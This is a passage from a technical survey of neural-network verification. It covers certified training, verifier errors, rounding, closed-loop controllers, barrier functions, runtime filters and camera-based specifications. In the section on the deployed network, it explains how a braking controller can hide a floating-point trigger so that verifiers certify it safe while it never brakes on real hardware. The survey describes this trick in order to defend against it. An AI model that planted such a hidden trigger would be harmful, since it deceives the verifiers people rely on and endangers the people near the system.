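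In the second, the GPUs divide up only the stored weights and reassemble each layer when they need it. The bounds are identical to the last bit, and peak memory falls by 34 to 39 per cent for wide networks. The saving disappears once the verifier starts splitting the problem into cases, because it must keep a separate set of slopes for every open case. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, these slopes filled about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that dividing up the slopes is the next step. Dividing up the weights may help compute a first bound for a very large network, but it does not reduce the number of cases.

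### Training networks that are easier to check

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units switch between on and off within the input set. Every output stays the same, but the new version is harder to verify. Certified training instead looks for weights that make verification easy.

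Ordinary training lowers the error on each example. Certified training also computes bounds on the outputs for all inputs near that example, and lowers the worst error that the bounds allow. This produces weights for which the bounds are tight. Using interval bounds alone greatly reduces accuracy, so the method MTL-IBP combines this worst-case error with the error on inputs found by an attack.

Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained in this way. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, is a harder collection than CIFAR-10.

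| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | Standard width | 84% | 66% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | Wide | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Standard width | 57% | 35% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | Standard width | 41% | 28% | 2% |

Ordinary training gets well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right. Training for a guarantee against changes of two grey levels therefore lowers accuracy by around ten percentage points. For changes of eight grey levels, accuracy falls by more than thirty points, and the guarantee still covers only about a third of the images. Losing that much accuracy would be a serious drawback for a camera-based controller. A controller with a few physical sensors may lose much less, but these figures are no evidence either way.

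The wide network classifies more images correctly than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN proves robustness for fewer images, 60 per cent compared with 66. The wide network could still be more robust, because α,β-CROWN left more of its images undecided. If all the undecided images turned out to be safe, the wide network's share would rise to about 75 per cent and the standard network's to about 73. Verification time now limits what researchers can learn about such networks.

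α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the competition's 60 questions about these classifiers. The share is low mostly because the designers deliberately included 18 questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and then allowed about six minutes for each. Certified training still makes most questions easier, since only 5 per cent of the original 60,000 timed out.

### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

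Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes give wrong answers. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without valid evidence. NeuralSAT did so 94 times, nnenum 58 times and α,β-CROWN once. Agate did so 955 times because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. Errors like Agate's are fairly harmless, because running the network on the reported input exposes them.

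A false "safe" verdict is more dangerous. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they notice such an error only if another program finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks are designed to expose these errors. In the 3-SAT benchmark, the designers know every answer in advance, and SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. On SoundnessBench, eight of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's were marked wrong.

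Some developers don't claim that their entrants are sound. SobolBox, for example, returns "safe" when a search over many sampled inputs suggests that no counterexample exists, and its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Another program, NNV, can fall back on a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Rounding affects even carefully designed verifiers. Exact fractions would avoid the problem, but Katz and colleagues estimated that they would make Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Reluplex used ordinary floating-point numbers. Every 5,000 steps, it measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They said that these checks and rebuilds increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

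Tolerances for rounding can also change what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification slightly, so one program could prove a network safe while another received credit for a "counterexample" just outside the permitted inputs. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers still don't penalise a program if its counterexample produces an output that misses the unsafe region by up to 0.0001, but such a counterexample no longer counts as proof that another program was wrong.

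### The network that actually runs

Even if a verifier used exact arithmetic, its proof may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows how large the effect of rounding can be. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0, because the format can't represent 2^24 + 1. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of operations also affects the result. In double precision with downward rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. GPUs often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run.

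An attacker can exploit this. Let g = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, and change the toy braking controller so that its command is

max(0, b − 10(1 − g)),

where b is the original command between 0 and 10. In exact arithmetic g is 1 and the controller behaves as before, so a correct verifier will prove it safe. On a single-precision chip that computes g in the order written, g is 0 and the car never brakes. This is like a hidden trigger, except that the trigger is the hardware and no sensor reading can reveal it in exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* built networks on this principle, and they misled every verifier in its tests.

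These were deliberate attacks. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, and a large enough safety margin could cover the difference, but somebody has to prove that the margin is large enough for the hardware being used. Fixed-point arithmetic makes this proof easier because it allows a firm limit on the rounding error. For a safety-critical controller, it is probably worth choosing the number format and the order of operations with verification in mind.

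### Proofs that another program can check

Checking the verifier's code directly is close to hopeless, because a mature verifier is a large program that relies on many libraries. Even the rules it uses to bound each type of operation need expert proofs. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates these proofs, but a correct rule can still be implemented incorrectly. The alternative is to check a certificate for each "safe" verdict.

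In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such certificates to Marabou. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's splits, with a short contradiction between linear inequalities at each leaf. On the collision-avoidance networks, producing proofs made verification 5.7 per cent slower on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search.

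The main drawback is proof size, because a hard network can need a great many leaves. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking a single leaf takes time proportional to the size of its inequalities and fractions, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing the whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. Many of the steps are unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed them, which made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller but increased verification time by 7 to 20 per cent.

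The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could affect it too. Researchers have since built a checker with its own proof of correctness, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes as the first for neural network verification. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues present a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format, so that users can choose an independent checker. The verifier produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests.

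*TorchLean* (2026) checks interval and CROWN-style bounds in the proof language Lean. It uses the same definition to run the network and to verify it, so nobody has to trust a translation between separate definitions.

The competition doesn't yet require any of this, so the 1,982 "safe" verdicts from α,β-CROWN still depend on trust in its code and arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues call proofs of safety a longer-term goal.

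## Verifying a controller that acts repeatedly

A verifier can prove that every single decision of a controller meets its specification, and the car can still crash. Suppose that the toy braking controller acts once a second, and that a command b lowers the speed by b metres per second before the next reading. In a simple model, one step takes the state (d, v) to

F(d, v) = (d − v, max(0, v − b)),

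where b is the command that the network gives at (d, v). The map F describes the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the car, and applying it k times gives the state after k steps.

Suppose the car starts 60 metres from the stopped vehicle, travelling at 30 metres per second, and the controller doesn't brake. A second later the car is 30 metres away at the same speed, and the controller brakes fully. After another second the car reaches the stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second. Neither decision violates the earlier specification, which required a force of at least 5 only within 10 metres. Full braking from the start would have stopped the car just in time, after 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 metres. The mistake was not braking at 60 metres, and only a specification about whole runs can catch it.

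Such specifications can be complicated. Bollig gives the example that whenever some variable reaches a critical threshold, it must soon fall back below it. Most of the results below concern the simplest kind, which requires that no run from a given set of starting states ever reaches an unsafe state.

### How hard the repeated question is

If the number of steps is fixed and the physics is also modeled by a ReLU network, chaining one copy of the controller and physics per step gives a single deep network. The methods from the previous section then apply, but 50 steps with a 300-unit controller give 15,000 units from the controller alone.

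In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm study a ReLU network of width 4 that turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, and then receives its own output as its next input. They ask whether some starting point in a given region leads to a given unsafe region within the horizon. The answer depends on how the problem states the horizon:

- In unary, where a horizon of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks to write, the problem is NP-complete.
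- In binary, where 1,000 takes only ten digits, it is NEXP-complete.
- With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable.

NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It provably contains problems outside P, so no polynomial-time method solves the binary version, even if P = NP. By contrast, the hardness of verifying a single decision still depends on an unproved assumption.

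"Undecidable" means that no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. A program can confirm that a loop is unsafe by checking longer and longer horizons until it finds a failure, but on a safe loop it never stops. The undecidability proof needs only one starting point, so the result does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

### A network that imitates a computer

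In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape of 0s and 1s, a head that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time before moving one place, and a finite table of rules. Every computer program can run on such a machine, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine in every case whether a machine will ever stop.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm store the tape in two numbers. They use the base-4 code from the narrow-network proof, where the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The number x₁ holds the tape to the left of the head, nearest symbol first. The number x₂ holds a few digits for the machine's internal state, followed by the tape from the head onwards. The network uses x₃ for intermediate results and x₄ as an error flag.

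Leave out the digits for the internal state, and suppose that x₁ is 1/4 (0.1 in base 4) and x₂ is 13/16 (0.31 in base 4). The head is then on a 1, with a 0 on either side. To move the head one place to the right, the network removes the first digit of x₂ and puts it at the front of x₁:

- x₂ becomes 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4;
- x₁ becomes (1/4 + 3)/4 = 13/16.

As in that earlier proof, the network has to handle invalid codes, and no continuous function can map every point of a box to a valid code unless it maps them all to the same code. So the network checks the digits as it reads them. At each step it computes an error that is 0 for valid digits and positive for invalid ones, and x₄ keeps the largest error so far. The unsafe region contains the points at which the machine has finished and x₄ is still 0, so a run that reads an invalid digit never counts as a failure.

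### What this means for ordinary controllers

Each move of the head multiplies part of the state, and any difference there between two starting points, by 4. After 15 steps, a difference of one billionth grows to about 1. Engineers usually want a controller to bring nearby states closer together instead. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm believe that the two harder cases do not arise for networks that never increase distances, but they leave the question open. They also say that their worst-case analysis does not explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

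The undecidability also requires exact numbers of unlimited length. A loop that stores four 32-bit numbers has at most 2^128 states, so every run eventually repeats a state, and a program could in principle check every state. No real computer could check that many, so rounding numbers to a fixed length makes the problem decidable but not easy.

Short horizons remain hard to verify even with some tolerance. For networks of width 6 with common smooth activations, the problem is NP-complete when the horizon is written in unary and the verifier only has to distinguish outputs within δ of the unsafe region from outputs more than 2δ away. The complexity of this version is open when the horizon is written in binary.

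### Reachable sets

The most direct way to verify a closed loop is to compute a set containing every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on up to the horizon. The system is safe for that long if there are no unsafe states in these sets or among the states it could pass through between control steps. Exact sets quickly become too complicated, so programs use simpler shapes that contain them, and the extra states in each shape carry over into the calculation for the next step.

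Suppose that each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin, as happens in some oscillating systems, and that the starting set is a square centred there. A program that stores only boxes with horizontal and vertical sides must enclose the rotated square in a box whose sides are √2 times as long. The box grows by the same factor at every step, so after ten steps its sides are 32 times as long as at the start and its area is 1,024 times as large. The true set never grows, and after ten rotations, which total 450 degrees, it is the original square again.

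Treating related quantities as independent loosens the bounds for a single network, and loosens them more when the controller runs in a loop. For example, if the next state is x + u and the controller gives u = −x, every state goes to 0 in one step, but a program that bounds x and u separately computes a range of possible states that doubles at every step.

Better shapes reduce both errors. A zonotope is a sum of line segments, such as a hexagon with parallel opposite sides, and rotating one gives another zonotope with no extra space. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error range, so it records how the quantities depend on each other. Programs can also split the starting set and follow each part separately, but splitting the range of each of 12 state variables in two gives 4,096 parts.

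### What the tools can verify

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition tests tools that verify controllers that act repeatedly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The table shows results for three of the tools on six questions.

| System | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
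|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not verified | no result | not verified |

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly slows down, and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does. The starting states cover gaps from 79 to 100 metres, but speeds vary by only 0.2 metres per second, so the proof does not cover most traffic situations.

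The quadrotor has the most state variables in the table, but its controller is not the hardest to verify. CORA proved in half a minute that the quadrotor settles at the right height. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only on a range of starting positions and velocities one hundredth as wide.

No tool verified the docking controller, although the spacecraft has only four state variables and fairly simple physics. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which makes the specification nonlinear. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed "explodes over time", in the report's words. JuliaReach could prove safety when the range of starting velocities was half as wide. These results suggest that the controller may well be safe and that the estimates of its reachable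 states are too loose.

A long horizon causes similar trouble. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified this controller only after reducing each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original set of starting states.

As with single networks, training can greatly affect how long verification takes. CORA verified the navigation controller trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points.

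The tools also find real failures. VerticalCAS is a set of nine small networks used to advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. CORA and CROWN-Reach analyzed it with the pilot's aircraft initially descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. If the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, the advice prevents a near collision at the two lower speeds but not at the two higher ones. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closest together, the advice works only at 19.5 feet per second.

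The result also depends on how the control loop is modeled. Three tools proved that a controller for a single pendulum brings it into the required range in time. The fourth, immrax, modeled the network as acting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and found a run that fails.

No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that the four tools settled nearly the same questions as in the previous year. Most of the progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach cut its time on one double-pendulum question from 40 minutes to 14.

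### Checking one step to cover all time

Reachable sets can guarantee safety only up to the horizon. An invariant removes this limit. It is a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. To prove that the system never leaves the set, it is enough to show that one step from any state in the set leads to a state in the set, because every later step then also starts inside it.

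Consider a car that always brakes fully, lowering its speed by 10 metres per second each second. For speeds up to 30, the distance it needs to stop is

S(v) = v + max(0, v − 10) + max(0, v − 20).

The states with d ≥ S(v) form an invariant. During one step of braking, the car covers v metres and the distance it needs to stop also falls by v, so d − S(v) stays the same. This short argument covers every starting state and every future step. It fails for the toy controller, which doesn't brake at d = 60, v = 30, where the car has exactly enough room to stop, and so leaves the car 30 metres short after one step.

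A barrier function describes an invariant by a formula. It is a function B that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x;
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x;
- if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(F(x)) ≥ 0.

For the fully braking car, B = d − S(v) works if the unsafe states are those with d < 0. For systems in continuous time, a condition on B's rate of change replaces the third condition. For instance, B must be increasing wherever it equals 0, so the state can't cross the boundary outwards.

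A Lyapunov function is for proving that a system settles at a target state, such as a drone hovering in place. Its value V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, like a kind of energy. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, require that whenever V(x) is below a threshold ρ, the next state stays inside a given box and

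V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x),

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. The states in the box with V below ρ then form an invariant. If κ is 0.1, V falls by at least 10 per cent at every step, and after 50 steps less than 1 per cent of it is left. Every run that starts in this set therefore approaches the target, so the set is called a region of attraction.

If the controller, the physics and B are all ReLU networks and the sets are boxes, checking the third barrier condition is an ordinary verification problem of deciding whether any state x has B(x) ≥ 0 and B(F(x)) < 0. This is still hard in the worst case, but it is decidable and involves only one step.

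This doesn't contradict the undecidability result, because some safe loops have no barrier function of this kind. If every safe loop had one, a program could alternate between checking longer horizons for a failure and checking one candidate network B after another. One search would always succeed, so the program could decide whether any given loop is safe, which the undecidability result rules out.

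### Finding the function

Checking a given function is a clearly defined task, but someone has to find the function first. For the car, the set of states with d ≥ 0 is safe but not invariant, because a fast car close to the obstacle can't stay in it. The set of states with v = 0 is invariant but useless, because it covers only parked cars. A useful function has to describe the boundary between states where the car can still stop in time and states where it can't. This boundary has a simple formula for a car, but nobody can write one down directly for a drone with 12 state variables.

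Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that finding such functions remains a challenge, especially if the invariant should be as large as possible. An older method, sum-of-squares programming, generally requires the physics and the function to be polynomials, and the user has to choose suitable terms in advance.

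Language models can now propose candidate functions. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model 105 systems, 25 of them with five or more state variables. Solvers or Lean checked each proposal, and the model revised the ones that failed. This produced proved functions for 81 systems. In one example with two state variables, the model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², whose invariant is a disc of radius 1. Solvers quickly proved three of the four conditions but ran out of time on the last, that the system moves inwards at the edge of the disc. The model then proved that condition in Lean. Where these systems needed a controller, the model proposed a short formula, so the results are not evidence about large trained networks.

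### Training the controller and the function together

For neural controllers, researchers usually make the function a second network and train both together. A common method repeatedly searches for states that violate the conditions and trains the networks on them. Once the search finds no more violations, a verifier has to prove that none exist. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) used this approach to produce the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor that steers by lidar (laser distance readings). Shi and colleagues report that the proof took 8.9 hours.

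Shi and colleagues instead train on the verifier's own bounds, as in certified training for image classifiers. Their method covers the whole box of states with small regions and splits the difficult ones during training. It then passes these regions to α,β-CROWN, which starts from them rather than from the whole box. The lidar controller trained this way took 0.8 hours to verify, and its region of attraction was 164 times larger.

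| System | State variables | Regions examined by the verifier | Verification time | Share of the box in the region of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 12 | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 17,940 | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Flat quadrotor, known state | 6 | 154 million | 49 s | 1% |
| Flat quadrotor, lidar | 8, including estimation errors | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the boxes differ in size. Still, going from two to eight variables multiplied the number of regions by more than 200 million, while the guarantee covered a much smaller share of the states. The "flat" quadrotors also move only in a vertical plane. Shi and colleagues say that verification may be fundamentally out of reach for systems with too many dimensions.

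Continuous time makes the check harder because the verifier must bound products of the function's slopes and the system's speeds. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that verification took about 4 seconds for systems with two variables and 21 hours for a cart and pole with four. For a planar quadrotor with six variables, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that the drone never leaves a certain set, not that it settles at the target. The paper's regions of attraction were far larger than those in earlier work, which explains some of the extra time.

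For a full quadrotor with 12 variables, the same researchers had no proof. They simulated more than a million runs, and all of them reached the target, but a longer search could often still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition. Such a state shows that the Lyapunov function is not a valid certificate, though the controller may still work.

Some methods reduce the work left for the verifier. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose form guarantees that V is positive away from the target, so this condition needs no check. It leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), training works on sets of states and stops only when the conditions hold everywhere, so no separate verification is needed.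 This moves the difficulty to training, which may never reach that point. For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) obtains strict guarantees, but only up to five dimensions.

These methods also need a model of the physics. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that single-network verifiers can check Lyapunov and barrier conditions if the user writes the whole condition as one computation. A benchmark from Ladner and colleagues replaces the physics of a two-dimensional quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate it. A proof then holds for the approximation, and applying it to the drone also requires a bound on the difference between the two.

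### Overriding an unverified network

A runtime filter, a small program between the network and the brakes, removes the need to verify the controller. It checks each command before the car carries it out and replaces any that would take the car out of an invariant. The network can be of any size, and even a hidden trigger in it can't make the car leave the invariant.

The toy controller crashes without a filter. With one, it may give any command b for which the next state still leaves enough room to stop, that is,

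d − v ≥ S(max(0, v − b)).

Otherwise the filter brakes fully. Here is a run that starts 60 metres away at 20 metres per second:

| Distance | Speed | Network's command | Filter's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | allows it | 40, 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | brakes with 10 | 20, 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | allows it | 10, 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | brakes with 10 | 0, 0 |

The car stops exactly at the limit. The proof uses only the formula for S and the fact that full braking preserves the invariant, so it doesn't depend on the network's weights.

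In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from a complex controller to a simple, verified one before the system leaves the states that the simple one can handle. Shielding does something similar for systems with finitely many states. It computes in advance which actions in each state make it possible to stay safe forever, and blocks the others. A shield for a continuous system needs a finite model of that system, and dividing each of 12 state variables into ten ranges gives a trillion states.

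A barrier-function filter changes the network's command as little as possible. At d = 40, v = 20, it would brake with a force of 5 instead of 10, because S(15) = 20 and the next distance is also 20. The filter needs a control barrier function, which guarantees that in every state of the set, at least one available action keeps the system in the set. In continuous time, the constraint is often linear in the action, so the filter can quickly find the closest permitted command.

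These functions can also be neural networks, in which case they must be verified too. Vertovec and colleagues proved six of them valid on an ordinary desktop computer, in 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes each. The largest had three hidden layers with 128, 256 and 128 units. A general-purpose solver verified only two of the six, and took 635 seconds on the one their method verified in 1.7 seconds. The function still has to cover the whole state space, so the filter has the same difficulty with high-dimensional systems as the methods above.

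A filter also depends on an accurate model of the system. If the road is wet and full braking lowers the speed by only 5 metres per second each second, a car at 30 metres per second needs 105 metres to stop instead of 60. A filter designed for a dry road would let the car get as close as 60 metres before braking, and the car would crash at 20 metres per second. An engineer can design for the wet road instead, but the filter will then interrupt the network much earlier even on dry days.

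The fallback has to be available in every state that the filter allows. A car can usually brake to a stop, although stopping in a fast lane may be dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that someone has proved it can continue safely. The filter guarantees only what its specification covers, and a network that never moves the car would also pass every check.

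Finally, the filter needs a measurement of the state, with a limit on its error. If the measured distance may be up to 5 metres too long, the filter must subtract 5 metres before checking it. Speed errors matter more because at 25 metres per second, each additional metre per second adds 3 metres to the stopping distance. Radar and wheel sensors may come with reliable error limits. If the distance comes from a camera image, another network usually estimates it, and the filter is only as trustworthy as that estimate.

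## Camera input: which images a guarantee must cover

For the toy controller, X is a box: distances from 0 to 10 and speeds from 10 to 30. A controller with camera input needs an X such as "every image in which a stopped car is five metres ahead", and nobody knows how to write that as a list of inequalities. The difficulty, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, is that the image depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road, as well as the distance.

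### A faster verifier would not help

Even with a verifier that answered every question instantly, an engineer would still have to supply X. If X were all the images in which a second network, trained to recognise pedestrians, reports one, it would include random patterns that the second network mistakes for pedestrians and omit images of pedestrians that it misses. A proof would show only that the controller brakes whenever the second network reports a pedestrian. The proof would hold even if both networks missed a person in a wheelchair.

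Some images don't determine the right command. In thick fog, an empty road and a road with a pedestrian can produce the same grey picture. A specification then contradicts itself if it requires braking for every image that a road with a pedestrian could produce and forbids braking for every image that an empty road could produce. This contradiction has nothing to do with running time, so even a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems wouldn't resolve it.

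### All images, or small changes to a photograph

The set of all pixel arrays is easy to define, but most arrays are noise, for which no command is correct. A specification covering all of them can therefore include only requirements that don't depend on the scene, such as keeping the braking command between 0 and 10. Capping the output ensures that without any verification. Requiring the controller to brake for every array would also be simple, but it would prevent the car from ever moving.

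A proof of local robustness around a recorded photograph covers sensor noise and some deliberate attacks on that photograph. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that it misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway. If the proof allows each pixel to change by up to two grey levels out of 255, it doesn't cover the same scene ten levels brighter. It also doesn't cover the view from slightly further left, because a pixel at the edge of a white line can change by 200 levels.

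Allowing larger changes doesn't solve this. With changes of up to 128 levels, every photograph can become the same uniform grey image, so a controller that is robust around all of them has to give the same command for every photograph. At dusk, much smaller changes can hide a pedestrian. If the pedestrian's coat has grey level 40 and the background has 46, changes of three levels can make both 43. The same limit can therefore be too tight to cover a change in daylight while still allowing changes that hide a pedestrian on a dark street.

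### Changes with a physical meaning

A few physical quantities often describe a change better than thousands of separate pixels. To vary contrast and brightness, replace each pixel value p by

a·p + b,

with a between 0.8 and 1.2, say, and b between −20 and 20. The photograph is fixed, so this is just a linear layer with two inputs, placed in front of the controller. The verifier then faces a network with two inputs, however many pixels there are. The pedestrian at dusk also stays visible, because 40a + b and 46a + b are never equal. But real sunlight also casts shadows and reflections, which no choice of a and b reproduces.

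To model a sticker, one can let the pixels in a small square take any values and keep the rest fixed. A 10-by-10 square has 5,625 possible positions in an 84-by-84-pixel image, so checking them all takes 5,625 verification problems with 100 free inputs each. A proof covers every sticker design, but only at that size and on that photograph.

Rotating a photograph takes one number, the angle, though the new pixel values depend on it nonlinearly. This can model a camera that tilts about the axis of its lens, but not a car that moves sideways, because near objects then shift more than distant ones and reveal what was behind them.

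To cover the images a moving camera could take, a guarantee needs a three-dimensional model of the scene. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes made of coloured, partly transparent blobs that a program has fitted to photographs. For a continuous range of camera positions and angles, its method computes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. In one example, the camera slides ten centimetres past a toy bulldozer. Nearer blobs hide those behind them, and their order can change as the camera moves. Merging all possible orders can give limits that allow a white pixel where no real view has one, so the method instead works out for each pair which blob hides the other. It handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. A proof over these images covers every view in the chosen range, but only of the modelled scene, so it doesn't cover images with a pedestrian if the model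 has none.

When the camera only has to find a known flat target, geometry can provide the formula that is missing for pedestrians. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) calculates the weights of its image model from the geometry of the camera and the target rather than learning them from data. This makes it possible to prove limits on the error of the estimated camera position.

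### The aircraft-taxiing proof

Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative model, a network that produces images. Their aircraft, a Cessna with a camera on its right wing, taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. A program shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The controller uses these 128 values to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ, and then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

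To train the generator, the researchers took 10,000 simulator images at random positions and headings on one 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two extra numbers between −1 and 1, which account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, mainly how much of a centre-line dash is in view. A second network scored how real each generated image looked, and training adjusted the generator to raise the scores. The generator was too complicated for most verifiers, so the researchers trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. The smaller network has four hidden layers of 256 units and about 232,000 weights and constants.

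Joining this generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128. X is a box again, and "every image" now means every image the generator can produce. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to bound the steering angle in each. They then worked out from these bounds which cells the aircraft could enter next.

They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it. The undecided cells on the runway are near the edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of straight ahead reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* repeated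 this calculation and found that the aircraft took 22 seconds to settle. A tighter method reduced the final region from 661 cells to 240.

Both proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Sydney Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. The generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so strictly speaking the proofs may not cover even the images used to train it. The researchers suggest also allowing small pixel changes to the generator's images, which would help cover more images. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

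A worse generator can make the proof easier. One version produced only views of the runway between two dashes. A proof based on it would be mathematically correct but would not cover any image with a dash in it. The researchers noticed this and rejected that version. They also found odd artefacts in images generated near the limits of the extra inputs' range, so they cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the possible pairs of values. The cut was sensible and hardly affected the match with the training images, but they made it after seeing the first verification results. A less careful team could remove inconvenient images in the same way.

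### Better image models

The emergency-braking benchmark from *Scalable Surrogate Verification* uses 32-by-32-pixel images and divides the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. That paper's method left 3,868 cells undecided with grey images at 20 control steps per second. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided all of them in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They settled more than half by computing reachable sets forwards from each cell, and most of the rest by working backwards from the crash states.

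| Image model | Parameters | Similarity to unseen simulator images (1 = identical) | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, grey | 430,000 | 0.45 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Earlier generator, colour | 3.86 million | 0.49 | – | – | all (too large for the GPU's memory) | – |
| New model, colour | 29,000 | 0.82 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

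Most of the crashes are unavoidable, because full braking in this benchmark slows the car at 7.93 m/s², which is too little to stop in time from about 32 per cent of the states.

The complete result for grey images is weaker evidence about a real car than the partial result for colour. The grey generator reproduces the average brightness of a scene but loses its structure, and each of its four extra inputs varies by only 0.01 in either direction. The new colour model's extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers. That is impossible when the inputs have no physical meaning. However, the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the colour model's 1,825 undecided cells.

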